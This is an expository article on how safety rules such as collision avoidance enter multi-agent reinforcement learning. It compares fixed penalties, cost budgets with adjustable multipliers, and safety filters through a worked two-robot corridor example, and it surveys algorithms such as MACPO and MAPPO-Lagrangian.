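# Penalties and hard constraints for safety rules in multi-agent reinforcement learning

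## How safety rules enter the training of several agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total of its future rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs, called agents, learn at the same time in the same surroundings. They may control robots in a warehouse, drones in formation or cars at a junction. Many of these applications have safety rules, typically that the machines must not collide. The designer can put such a rule into the reward as a penalty, so that a collision lowers the score, or keep it outside the reward as a constraint, so that no score makes up for a collision. The choice matters because the reward usually covers other goals too, such as finishing the job and finishing it quickly, and gains on those goals can outweigh a penalty.

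### Agents, policies and the team reward

The true situation at a given moment, with every position, load and speed, is the state. An agent rarely has access to all of it, and what its sensors deliver is its observation. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe training as a loop: every agent picks an action, the actions together change the state, and each agent then receives a reward and a fresh observation. One run of the loop from the starting state to the end is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

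$$G=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R_t .$$

An agent's policy is the rule by which it turns its observations so far into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The policies of all the agents, taken together, form the joint policy, and this is what training searches for. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, writes it as a product,

$$\pi(\mathbf a\mid \mathbf h)=\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid h_i),$$

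where $h_i$ is the history of what agent $i$ has observed and done. A joint policy of this form is a product policy: each agent draws its action independently of the others, given what it has observed. Two such agents cannot toss a common coin to settle who goes first unless both can observe the coin.

In a cooperative team, all agents receive the same team reward, no matter which agent caused it. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a warehouse with a hundred robots, where every robot may receive a reward when any order is completed.

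Such teams mostly train centrally and then act separately. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use any information, including the full state and the policies of all the agents. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato explains that training commonly uses a central critic, a network that estimates how good a joint action is and is not used after training. If a safety rule forbids collisions, the trainer can count every collision knowing where all the agents were, but the agents later have to avoid collisions using only their own sensors.

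### Two robots and one corridor

Two warehouse robots, A and B, start at opposite ends of a corridor one robot wide, and each has a load to carry through it. The corridor bends, so a robot that drives straight in cannot tell whether the other is already inside. It can also stop at the entrance and look, which takes four steps. Each delivery earns the team 10 points, each step that a robot spends on its way loses 0.1, and a collision loses 5. (The figures serve only to keep the arithmetic easy.)

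Written out, the combined reward is a weighted sum:

$$R(s,\mathbf a)=w_{\text{task}}\,r_{\text{task}}(s,\mathbf a)+w_{\text{rule}}\,r_{\text{rule}}(s,\mathbf a)+w_{\text{eff}}\,r_{\text{eff}}(s,\mathbf a).$$

The task term $r_{\text{task}}$ counts the deliveries in the current step. The rule term $r_{\text{rule}}$ is −1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. The efficiency term $r_{\text{eff}}$ is −1 for every robot still under way. The weights are 10, 5 and 0.1 respectively, so one collision subtracts as much reward as fifty robot-steps, or half of what a delivery adds. Multiplying all three weights by the same positive number does not change which joint policies are best. A rule term can also reward compliance, for instance with a bonus for a robot that gives way.

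Two robots that never move satisfy the no-collision rule, so designers usually combine the rule term with a reward for the task. For self-driving cars, Albrecht and colleagues sketch a reward with a large deduction for a collision, a bonus for short driving times, and smaller deductions for abrupt braking and frequent lane changes. Each car has its own reward and its own incentive to finish quickly, whereas the two robots share a single reward.

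### Three places for the no-collision rule

One way a safety rule can enter training is as a penalty in the reward, as in the formula above. Suppose that B is inside the corridor in one of every twenty episodes when A arrives, and ignore discounting and any time a bump or a wait takes. If A drives straight in without looking, the team loses an average of 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 points per episode. If A stops to look, the team loses 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 points. Driving straight in is better by 0.15 points, so training that works properly will teach A to do it.

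The designer can instead take collisions out of the reward and count them separately. The count is the cost, and the most of it that the team may run up is the budget. With $r$ for the task and efficiency terms, $c$ for the cost and $d$ for the budget, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,\mathbf a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,\mathbf a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

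If the budget is 0.02 collisions per episode, a robot that always drives in without looking exceeds it, because it causes 0.05. Robot A may skip the look in at most two episodes out of five, since 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. This limit is the same whether skipping the look saves four steps or four hundred. Training often enforces a budget through a multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the team exceeds the budget and falls when it does not.

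Researchers call this kind of problem a constrained Markov game. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) combines one team reward with separate costs and budgets for each agent. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) uses a single cost for the whole team and a single budget per episode. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes shared constraints as the typical choice for cooperative teams.

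The last place a safety rule can enter is between the policy and the motors. A safety filter checks each command before the robot carries it out, and changes "drive in" to "wait" if the corridor is occupied. The filter needs to know whether the corridor is occupied, so the warehouse would have to fit a sensor there or let the robots share their positions. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, similarly sort the learning methods for safe teams into penalties, constrained problems, and shields or filters. They add that building a valid shield takes expert knowledge of the domain, and more of it for a team than for one robot.

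### Soft penalties and hard constraints

A soft penalty is a deduction from the reward for breaking a rule, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. The 5-point deduction for a collision is a soft penalty, and saving four steps was enough to outweigh it. A hard constraint is a requirement that no amount of reward can outweigh. Hard constraints differ a great deal in how much they require.

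A constraint that binds on average limits an expected total, as the budget of 0.02 does. Individual episodes may contain collisions, even several. Still, the average says something about single episodes. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a work on single agents, use the inequality

$$\Pr\big[\text{at least one unsafe state}\big]\ \le\ \mathbb E\big[\text{number of unsafe states}\big].$$

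If every collision counts as one unsafe state and nothing is discounted, a budget of 0.02 keeps the share of episodes with any collision at 2 per cent or less. A team can stay under that share and still exceed the budget. For example, a team that collides in only 1 per cent of episodes, but three times in each, averages 0.03 collisions per episode.

A constraint that binds in every state allows no exceptions at all. With $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ for the states in which the robots touch, it requires

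$$\Pr_\pi\big[s_t\notin S_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{for all } t\big]=1 .$$

Zhang and colleagues define safety in this way, as zero violation, because they hold that real robots need nothing less.

A constraint on every action requires $\mathbf a_t$ to belong to a set $A_{\text{ok}}(s_t)$ of actions permitted in the current state. "Do not enter while the other robot is inside" is such a constraint. It prevents collisions only if the permitted set is well chosen. If two robots are approaching each other inside the corridor too fast to brake in time, no action can keep them apart, so the constraint has to apply earlier, at the entrance. The constraint's protection also depends on what the system knows. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a test screens every action at execution, and its protection holds provided that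 the estimate of the safety cost is accurate and a workable fallback action exists.

If costs are never negative, limiting their long-term average to a budget of zero also constrains every step, because they can average zero only if all of them are zero, apart from events of probability zero. *Constrained MARL for Coexisting TN-NTN Resource Allocation* (2026), which studies radio networks on the ground and above it, uses this to replace a constraint on each step with one on the long-term average. It first sets all negative costs to zero, since otherwise a very safe step could offset an unsafe one. However, Zhang and colleagues report that multiplier methods become unstable in training when the budget is zero.

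### Why several agents make it harder

So far, A has been able to stay safe by stopping, looking, and entering the corridor if it is empty. This works when B is already inside or far away, but if both robots arrive together, they both stop, see an empty corridor, and drive in. Actions that each agent judges to be safe can therefore be hazardous in combination. Gu and colleagues make the same point with two cars that enter an unprotected junction, unaware of each other.

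Randomizing the robots' choices does not solve this problem under a product policy. If each robot enters with probability one half, both enter a quarter of the time and both wait another quarter. A fixed asymmetry, such as "A always goes first", or a signal that both can observe would help. The fixed asymmetry is simple to state, but the robots have to learn it together by trial and error.

A and B also learn at the same time. A loses 5 points for a collision and 0.4 for a look, so it scores higher on average by driving in without looking as long as B is in the corridor less than 8 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent, A gains 0.15 points per episode by not looking. If B then learns a route that puts it in the corridor 10 per cent of the time, A loses 0.1 points per episode by not looking, although its own behaviour hasn't changed. Albrecht and colleagues call this non-stationarity, because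 each agent's environment includes the other agents and changes as they learn. An agent's record of safe behaviour therefore holds only for the partners with which it built that record.

A shared penalty doesn't show which agents were at fault. If a third robot, C, is at its charging point during the collision, it loses 5 points just like the two that crashed. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this problem, called multi-agent credit assignment, with a shared reward. Three robots try to pick up items, two of them succeed together, and the third receives the same +1 for a failed attempt. One remedy is to estimate values for joint actions. Another is to estimate how the reward would have changed if one agent had taken a default action instead, though it is often unclear what the default should be.

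By that comparison, C is not responsible for the collision in the corridor. A and B are each fully responsible, because there would have been no collision if either had waited. If both robots change their behavior accordingly, they will both wait.

Moving the rule from the reward to a cost also leaves open how to assign violations to agents. In the formulation of Gu and colleagues, each agent's immediate cost depends on the state and its own action, and the other agents affect it only through later states. They argue that this is realistic, giving the example of a car that runs a red light and makes traffic dangerous a little later. A head-on collision is harder to represent because it depends on two simultaneous moves, and the cost can register it only in the next state. *SafeDiSTL* lets the cost depend on the joint action, which captures the collision directly but again leaves one number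 for the whole team. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) extends earlier results from individual constraints to team constraints of this kind. Under a team budget, A may use up the entire allowance of 0.02 and leave B none. With separate budgets, the designer must decide whether to count a collision against A, B or both.

### Other meanings of "soft" and "hard"

Papers disagree on what "soft" and "hard" mean, mostly over how to classify a budget on expected cost. Under the definitions above, this budget is a hard constraint that must hold on average. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a survey that does not cover multi-agent systems, places it with penalties in the lowest level of safety, "soft", and reserves "hard" for constraints that hold at every time step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary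 Reinforcement Learning* also calls it "a soft statistical statement". *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) classifies multiplier methods as soft, along with changes to the reward. Zhang and colleagues use "soft" for terms in the objective, treat budgets as a separate approach, and use "hard" to mean zero violation.

Other papers use "hard constraint" differently. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), hard constraints are those the method actively enforces during training. The factory study *SAT-MARL* (2020) counts "soft and hard constraint violations" by teams trained under different reward schemes.

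Classifications of the same algorithm can conflict. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) lists constrained policy optimisation, a well-known single-agent algorithm, among methods that satisfy a constraint at each step. Wachi and colleagues list it among methods for a budget on expected total cost. The second label better fits the multi-agent version by Gu and colleagues, whose constraint is an expected discounted sum. A constraint's formula is a better guide than its name to what it limits. For example, the "state constraint" defined by Wachi and colleagues limits the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so it applies on average.

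"Cost" is also ambiguous. In control engineering papers, it often means the task objective that the controller minimises, which is the reward with its sign reversed, rather than a measure of broken rules.

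## What a fixed penalty can and cannot enforce

A fixed penalty acts as a price on breaking a rule, and an agent pays it whenever breaking the rule earns more on average.

### The break-even penalty

Suppose that robot A can now avoid the corridor by taking a longer aisle that no other robot uses. The corridor is a shortcut that saves 10 steps, worth 0.1 points each, and carries a 2 per cent risk of a collision. With a penalty of $w$ points per collision, taking the shortcut changes the team's average reward by

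$$10\times 0.1-0.02\,w .$$

This is a gain as long as $w$ is below 50. The 5-point penalty from the earlier example takes away only 0.1 points on average, so A would take the shortcut every time.

For a shortcut that saves $n$ steps at a collision risk of $q$, the break-even penalty is $0.1\,n/q$. With a penalty of $w$, A therefore accepts a risk of up to $0.1\,n/w$. At a penalty of 60, that is 1.7 per cent to save 10 steps, but 17 per cent to save 100. Unlike a budget, the penalty sets no limit on how often A runs the risk. If A makes five trips per episode instead of one, the calculation for each trip is the same, but the expected number of collisions is five times as high.

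Suppose the designer measures the risk of 2 per cent, works out the break-even penalty of 50, and sets the penalty to 60 to leave a margin. A takes the long aisle and never collides. Later, traffic in the corridor thins out and the risk falls to 1 per cent. The break-even penalty is now 100, so if A is still learning, it will switch to the shortcut and collide in 1 per cent of episodes, more often than it did in heavier traffic. With a penalty of 40, A takes the shortcut from the start. If traffic then grows, its collision rate rises to 2.5 per cent, where the average deduction equals the 1 point saved. Above that risk, A switches to the long aisle and stops colliding.

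If A stopped learning before the traffic changed, the penalty can no longer change its behaviour. A will keep using a shortcut it learned when the risk was 2 per cent, even if the risk rises to 10 per cent. A policy trained under a budget and then frozen has the same weakness.

In a team, the risk also depends on what the other agents have learned. Suppose that B has the same choice of routes, and that the 2 per cent risk arises only if both robots use the corridor. The team then saves 2 points minus $0.02\,w$ if both use it, 1 point if only one does, and nothing if neither does. If the penalty $w$ is below 50, both should use the corridor. If it is above 50, A should take whichever route B isn't using, but the penalty doesn't determine which robot gets the corridor.

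### When no weight selects the best permitted action

Raising the penalty moves an agent from riskier choices to safer ones, but the agent can skip some of the choices in between. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018), a paper on single-agent planning, gives an example in which the agent chooses once among three actions. The rule allows a failure probability of at most 0.004 times the expected reward, so an action with an expected reward of 50 may fail in 20 per cent of cases. The third action breaks this rule, and the second has the highest expected reward of the two that satisfy it. The paper then replaces the rule with a penalty, deducting $M$ times the failure probability from the reward. The third and riskiest action scores highest when $M$ is below 125, the first and safest scores highest when $M$ is above 125, and the two tie at exactly 125. No value of $M$ makes the second action score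 highest.

The corridor example can show why. Again, only A can choose its route, but it now has a third option of driving through the corridor slowly. This saves 4 steps instead of 10 and halves the collision risk to 1 per cent. The designer wants at most 0.01 collisions per episode, so driving slowly is the best permitted option. The table gives the net gain in points over the long aisle at three penalties.

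| Route | Time saved, in points | Collision risk | Penalty 30 | Penalty 50 | Penalty 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long aisle | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor, slow | 0.4 | 1% | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Corridor, fast | 1.0 | 2% | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

Slow driving beats the long aisle only if the penalty is below 40, and it beats fast driving only if the penalty is above 60, so no penalty makes slow driving the best of the three.

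We can plot each route as a point, with its collision risk on the horizontal axis and the reward from the time it saves on the vertical axis. For a given penalty $w$, routes with the same combined reward lie on a straight line of slope $w$, and the best route is the one on the highest such line. The line from the long aisle to fast driving has a height of 0.5 at a risk of 1 per cent. Slow driving has that risk but saves only 0.4, so its point lies below the line and no penalty makes it the best route. If slow driving saved 6 steps, worth 0.6, its point would lie above the line, and any penalty between 40 and 60 would select it.

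The sliding line can touch only the convex envelope of the points, which is the shape a string would take if pulled tight over them from above. A weighted sum therefore reaches only points on this envelope.

Every policy that a penalty does select is the best one for some budget. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return without the penalty and $C(\pi)$ for the expected number of collisions, and let $\pi_w$ maximise $J-wC$. Then for any policy $\pi$ with no more collisions than $\pi_w$,

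$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi_w)-w\,\big[C(\pi_w)-C(\pi)\big]\ \le\ J(\pi_w).$$

So $\pi_w$ is the best policy for a budget of exactly $C(\pi_w)$. In the corridor, the penalty selects the best route for a budget of either 0 or 0.02, but the designer wanted 0.01.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case against fixed penalties for requirements that are not negotiable. They write about deep learning as a whole, not about reinforcement learning. Their worked example has a single number $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, and the task is to make $\cos x$ as small as possible while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$. Since the cosine falls and the sine rises over this range, the best permitted choice is to go right up to the limit, $x=\arcsin\epsilon$. The penalised version is to minimise

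$$\cos x+c\,\sin x .$$

This curve is an arch for every non-negative $c$, so its lowest point is at one of its ends. For $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $x=\pi/2$, where the sine is 1 and exceeds the limit. For $c$ above 1, it is at $x=0$, where the sine is 0 and the objective is at its worst. With a limit of 0.5, no value of $c$ gives the correct answer, $x=\pi/6$.

Ramirez and colleagues also state when a fixed weight works. If the objective and the constraint are both convex, and a multiplier exists at the best permitted point, using that multiplier as the weight makes the point a minimum of the weighted sum. Neural networks rarely meet the convexity condition. To check whether the trade-off curve has a dent at the required level, the designer would need to know the curve around that level, which requires solving the constrained problem first.

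In practice, it can be hard to tell whether no penalty weight gives the desired result or the search has missed one that does. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent, and tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest weights left the average at 54 per cent or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75 per cent or more. They note that a finer search might have found a weight that lands on 70. The experiment shows that the result can jump over the target between neighbouring tested weights, but it is weaker evidence than the cosine example that a suitable weight may not exist.

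Critics also object that fixed penalties make designers less accountable. A designer who relaxes a hard constraint has to change a stated limit, and others can see and contest the change. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the rule, but it can pass for routine tuning. These critics accept that a penalty is often the better choice for a preference without a clear threshold, such as smoother driving.

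### What changes if the policy may randomise

If A can choose its route at random, it can drive fast in half of the episodes and take the long aisle in the other half. This averages 0.01 collisions per episode, as required, and saves an average of 0.5 points, more than the 0.4 from driving slowly. Changing the proportions can produce any average on the straight line between the results of these two routes, so the boundary of attainable results no longer has a dent.

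A fixed penalty still doesn't select the right mixture. Always driving fast is best if the penalty is below 50, and always taking the long aisle is best if it is above 50. At exactly 50, both routes and every mixture of them have the same combined reward, so training may end with any of them. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) analyses a similar single-agent example. The agent can stay where it is for no reward, or leave for a reward of 1 and then fail. With the paper's discounting and a small permitted risk, the best policy is to leave with a probability of 0.1. This policy is optimal only when the penalty is 10, but at that penalty every other probability, including always leaving, is equally good. The paper concludes that a penalty alone is poorly suited to tasks that permit some risk. The difficulty remains even with a zero duality gap, which means that the value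 the multiplier method aims at equals the best permitted value.

To mix two joint plans, a team of robots needs a random signal that they can all observe, such as a shared coin flip. If each robot randomises independently, the team will sometimes combine actions in ways that belong to neither plan, and the dent in the trade-off curve can remain. Ayton and Williams, whose algorithm returns a deterministic policy, cite earlier arguments that randomised policies are hard to execute reliably, particularly with several agents. They add that deterministic policies are easier for people to interpret and repeat.

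A designer might also not want the mixture, because A's gain of 0.1 points over slow driving comes from running twice the intended risk in half of the episodes. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, which studies single agents, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) similarly object that average constraints allow optimal policies that combine rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent excessive caution. In a simulated driving task, their agent with an average constraint kept its mean cost just below the budget but often exceeded the budget in individual episodes. When they instead constrained the cost above the budget, the agent had far less of this excess cost, for a relatively small loss of return.

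### When a large enough penalty does suffice

A penalty can still enforce a rule that allows no violations. In the corridor, any penalty above 50 makes the long aisle, which carries no risk, the best route. The threshold is the highest ratio of points saved to risk added among the available routes. If A could also move slowly through the corridor at a collision risk of 0.01 per cent and save one step, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000 to deter it.

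Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty enforces safety for one controller that knows the state of a deterministic system. They divide the states into those from which the controller can avoid failure forever and those from which failure is unavoidable. A robot that is still upright but has already rolled off the edge of a shelf is in a state of the second kind. If failure always occurs within some fixed number of steps $T$ after entering such a state, there is a finite threshold above which any penalty makes every optimal controller safe, and these controllers earn the highest return that any safe controller can. Raising the penalty further does not change which controllers are optimal.

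In discrete time, a sufficient threshold is

$$p^{*}=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_{\text{doomed}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the most reward the controller could collect on the way to failure, with $R_{\text{doomed}}$ as the highest reward per step in a doomed state. The second compares the highest reward for a step that does not lead to a safe state, $R_{\text{out}}$, with the lowest reward for one that does, $R_{\text{in}}$. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any safe state under the best safe controller. The factor in front offsets discounting, which shrinks the penalty because it arrives up to $T$ steps late. At $\gamma=0.9$, the factor is about 8 if failure takes 20 steps and about 68 if it takes 40. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest doomed state the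 designer can identify. For the robots, this would mean penalising them for entering the corridor too fast to brake in time, instead of waiting for the impact.

The threshold also depends heavily on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues computed it for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the target orbit, a penalty of 1 was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the target height regardless of its speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could now collect reward even after failure had become unavoidable. When they instead deducted points for high speed and for using the thruster, it had to be 136, because these deductions gave some safe states a lower value than states where failure was unavoidable. Each robot's loss of 0.1 points per step is the same type of deduction,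 so an efficiency term can raise the penalty needed for safety.

Penalties also have some practical support. Massiani and colleagues cite a single-agent benchmark in which penalty methods satisfied the constraints and outperformed algorithms designed for constrained problems, including constrained policy optimisation.

If every robot observes the full state, the team is equivalent to one controller that chooses joint actions, and the theorem should carry over to the best joint policies. The corridor robots don't meet this condition because A can't see round the bend. Given what A can see, entering the corridor leads to a collision only some of the time. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to uncertain systems as long as some policy is certain to be safe. If no policy is, they expect penalties to produce worse policies than a limit on risk would. They also leave open whether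 a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy, as it usually does in multi-agent learning.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, derive a bound that also holds under randomness, again for a single agent. They add the cost accumulated so far to the state, so that the agent knows how much of its allowance it has used. An episode whose total cost $D$ stays within the limit $d$ incurs no penalty. One that exceeds the limit loses $\lambda D$. The agent thus maximises

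$$\mathbb E[\text{return}]-\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[D\cdot \mathbf 1\{D>d\}\big],$$

where the last factor is 1 in episodes over the limit and 0 in all others.

The argument for the bound is short. Let $\Psi^{*}$ be the best return without any constraint and $\overline\Psi$ the best return of a policy that never exceeds the limit. The second policy incurs no penalty, so the penalised optimum must score at least $\overline\Psi$. Its return before the penalty is at most $\Psi^{*}$. Its expected penalty can therefore be no larger than $\Psi^{*}-\overline\Psi$. Since every episode over the limit costs more than $d$, this gives

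$$\Pr[D>d]\ \le\ \frac{\Psi^{*}-\overline\Psi}{\lambda\,d}.$$

Choosing $\lambda\ge(\Psi^{*}-\overline\Psi)/(\alpha d)$ is enough to keep the share of such episodes at or below $\alpha$. For example, if ignoring the limit gains at most 1 point, and no more than 1 per cent of episodes may have more than one collision, a weight of 100 is enough.

A similar bound applies to the budget on expected cost. Its denominator is the gap between the budget and the highest expected cost that any policy can reach in episodes that stay within the limit. If some policy can incur a cost exactly equal to the budget in every episode, the gap is zero and the bound no longer gives a finite penalty weight.

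Both bounds guarantee only that the policy is permitted, so it may be much more cautious than the rule requires and earn less reward than the best permitted policy. Jiang and colleagues also show that a modified penalty gives a policy that is optimal for some limit on the share of bad episodes. That limit depends on the weight $\lambda$, so the designer must again choose $\lambda$ before knowing the limit.

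A different form of penalty can reach the slow route through the corridor. Instead of charging for every collision, the designer charges only for the amount by which the average exceeds the budget:

$$J(\pi)-\kappa\,\max\{0,\ C(\pi)-d\}.$$

With a budget of 0.01, the long aisle scores 0, slow driving 0.4 and fast driving $1-0.01\,\kappa$, so slow driving wins for any $\kappa$ above 60. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes P3O, a single-agent algorithm that uses this form. Its penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on the violation itself from their criticism. However, such a penalty depends on an average over many episodes, so the designer can't simply add it to the reward at each collision. The designer has to state the budget, and the training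 algorithm has to estimate the average and compare it with that budget.

### Why very large penalties hamper learning

Theorems about penalty thresholds describe the best policy, which training has to find from a limited number of noisy episodes. A designer who doesn't know the threshold can choose a very large penalty to exceed it, but training may still not find that policy.

Collisions are rare, and each one incurs the full penalty at once. While a robot collides in 2 per cent of its episodes, a penalty of $w$ adds noise to the return with a standard deviation of $w\sqrt{0.02\times0.98}=0.14\,w$. This is 7 points for a penalty of 50 and 70 points for a penalty of 500. The robot must also learn about smaller differences from the same return, such as the 1 point it gains by taking a route that is 10 steps shorter. Estimating an average return with a standard error of half a point takes about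 200 episodes at the lower penalty and about 20,000 at the higher one. Belouadah and colleagues describe the same effect in the gradient estimates that training uses to adjust the policy. Large penalty coefficients amplify the variance of these estimates and can make the policy too cautious.

Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration. Early in training, A has not yet learned to stop and look, so it often collides in the corridor. With a penalty of 500, a few collisions may be enough to make A avoid the corridor. It then gets no practice at entering carefully, so it can't discover that doing so is safe. In a team, a similar effect can stop agents from attempting any task that brings them close together.

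Excessive caution can also come from the way neural networks generalise. In the theory of Massiani and colleagues, a penalty above the threshold lowers only the values of doomed states. They point out that this no longer holds when a network approximates the values, because the same parameters then determine the values of both safe and doomed states. A very large penalty for entering the corridor too fast may therefore also lower the estimated value of entering it at a safe speed.

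Some results from Belouadah and colleagues fit this pattern. They compared single-agent methods on simulated tasks with a cost budget of 25. One method, EPO, solves a series of problems with increasingly large penalties. In a task with a four-legged walking robot, it used only 13.9 of the budget and reached a return of 2,755. Their own method, which combines a multiplier with a correction that acts only during violations, used 24.5 and reached 3,232. With a humanoid robot, EPO again used less of the budget and reached a lower return. In a third locomotion task, however, EPO had a lower cost and a slightly higher average return. The methods differ in more than penalty size, so the comparison is only indirect evidence of its effect.

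Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, but the quantities in their formula are often hard to obtain. Jiang and colleagues' algorithm instead starts with a chosen weight and lowers it towards the smallest sufficient one. If the highest total cost in the last few episodes is within the limit, the algorithm reduces the weight by 5 per cent, down to a fixed minimum. Otherwise it leaves the weight unchanged.

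## Cost budgets and adjustable multipliers for teams

A designer who fixes the penalty for each violation finds out only afterwards how many violations the team commits. A budget instead lets the designer set the acceptable number of violations, and the training algorithm searches for a penalty that keeps the team within that limit.

### How training adjusts a multiplier

As before, the team should maximise its expected return $J(\pi)$ while keeping its expected cost $C(\pi)$ within the budget $d$. The multiplier method combines the two into one expression, the Lagrangian:

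$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,[C(\pi)-d],\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

If a joint policy stays within the budget, the minimum of this expression over $\lambda$ is $J(\pi)$, at $\lambda=0$. If the policy exceeds the budget, increasing $\lambda$ lowers the value without limit. The best permitted policy therefore maximises this minimum, $\max_\pi\min_\lambda L$. This form is hard to train on directly, so the method reverses the order and works on $\min_\lambda\max_\pi L$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$.

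Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard algorithm. They use safety scores that must stay above a threshold, so their signs are the reverse of those here. Starting from $\lambda=0$, each round has three steps:

1. Train the joint policy on $r-\lambda c$ with the current $\lambda$.
2. Run the policy and estimate its expected cost $\hat C$.
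3. Update the multiplier, with a step size $\beta$ and a cap $\lambda_{\max}$:

$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \min\big\{\lambda_{\max},\ \max\{0,\ \lambda+\beta(\hat C-d)\}\big\}.$$

Robot A again has three routes: the long aisle (no saving, no risk), slow driving (0.4 points saved, 1 per cent risk) and fast driving (1 point saved, 2 per cent risk). Its budget is 0.01 collisions per episode. With $\beta=2000$, an excess of 0.01 raises the multiplier by 20. At multipliers of 0, 20 and 40, A drives fast and exceeds the budget each time. At 60, A takes the long aisle and has no collisions, so the multiplier drops back to 40. The multiplier then keeps alternating between 40 and 60, and A alternates between fast driving and the long aisle.

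Over many rounds, A averages 0.01 collisions and 0.5 points, the same as the best random mixture of routes. But A uses only one route in each round. If training stops after a round in which the multiplier is 40, the deployed robot has twice the permitted collision rate. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 50, but A still uses one route at a time because its preferred route switches when the multiplier crosses 50.

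### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

Gu and colleagues developed two algorithms that apply cost budgets to teams whose agents share a reward but have separate costs. Both update the agents one after another, so that robots A and B do not both learn to wait after the same collision. If A updates first and B's update takes A's new policy into account, B can learn that only one robot needs to give way.

This ordering has a mathematical basis in the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. The advantage of a joint action is the sum of the agents' individual advantages, provided that each is measured given the actions of the agents before it in the order:

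$$A(s,a^{1},\dots,a^{n})=\sum_{j=1}^{n}A^{j}(s,a^{1},\dots,a^{j-1},a^{j}).$$

If every agent in turn finds an improvement, the team as a whole improves. The algorithm draws a new random order in each iteration.

Costs need a different argument, because each agent has its own budget and the others can push it over. Gu and colleagues bound agent $i$'s cost after everyone has updated from $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$:

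$$C_i(\bar\pi)\ \le\ C_i(\pi)+\Delta_i(\bar\pi^{i})+\nu_i\sum_{h=1}^{n}D(\pi^{h},\bar\pi^{h}),\qquad \nu_i=\frac{4\gamma\,\max|A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the estimated change in cost from agent $i$'s own new policy. $D$ measures how much an agent's action probabilities have changed in the state where they changed most, and $A_i$ is the advantage computed for agent $i$'s cost instead of the reward. The last term is a safety margin that covers all the agents' policy changes. As long as every agent's policy changes little, each agent can control its own cost without knowing the others' new policies.

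The idealised algorithm lets each agent choose only among policies for which this bound stays within its budget. Gu and colleagues prove that the return then never falls between iterations and that every joint policy stays within every budget. This requires the starting policy to meet the budgets too, so the team must be safe before it begins learning. The policy changes must also be tiny. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\nu_i$ is 39,600 times the largest cost advantage. If that advantage is 1 and an agent has 0.01 of its budget left, all agents' changes together may total at most 0.00000025, unless that agent's own update lowers its cost.

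The practical version, Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), therefore relaxes the conditions. It limits the average policy change across visited states instead of the largest, and replaces the return and the costs with linear approximations around the current policy. The resulting joint policy can exceed a budget. When that happens and each agent has one cost, MACPO takes a recovery step that ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. The proof covers only the idealised algorithm, so evidence that MACPO is safe has to come from experiments.

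MAPPO-Lagrangian is simpler than MACPO. Each agent has a multiplier for each of its costs and learns from its reward advantage minus its cost advantages, weighted by those multipliers. A clipping rule from PPO removes the incentive to move action probabilities far in one update, which avoids the need for MACPO's matrix, whose size grows with the square of the number of network parameters. A single budget for the whole team, as in *SafeDiSTL*, would need only one multiplier.

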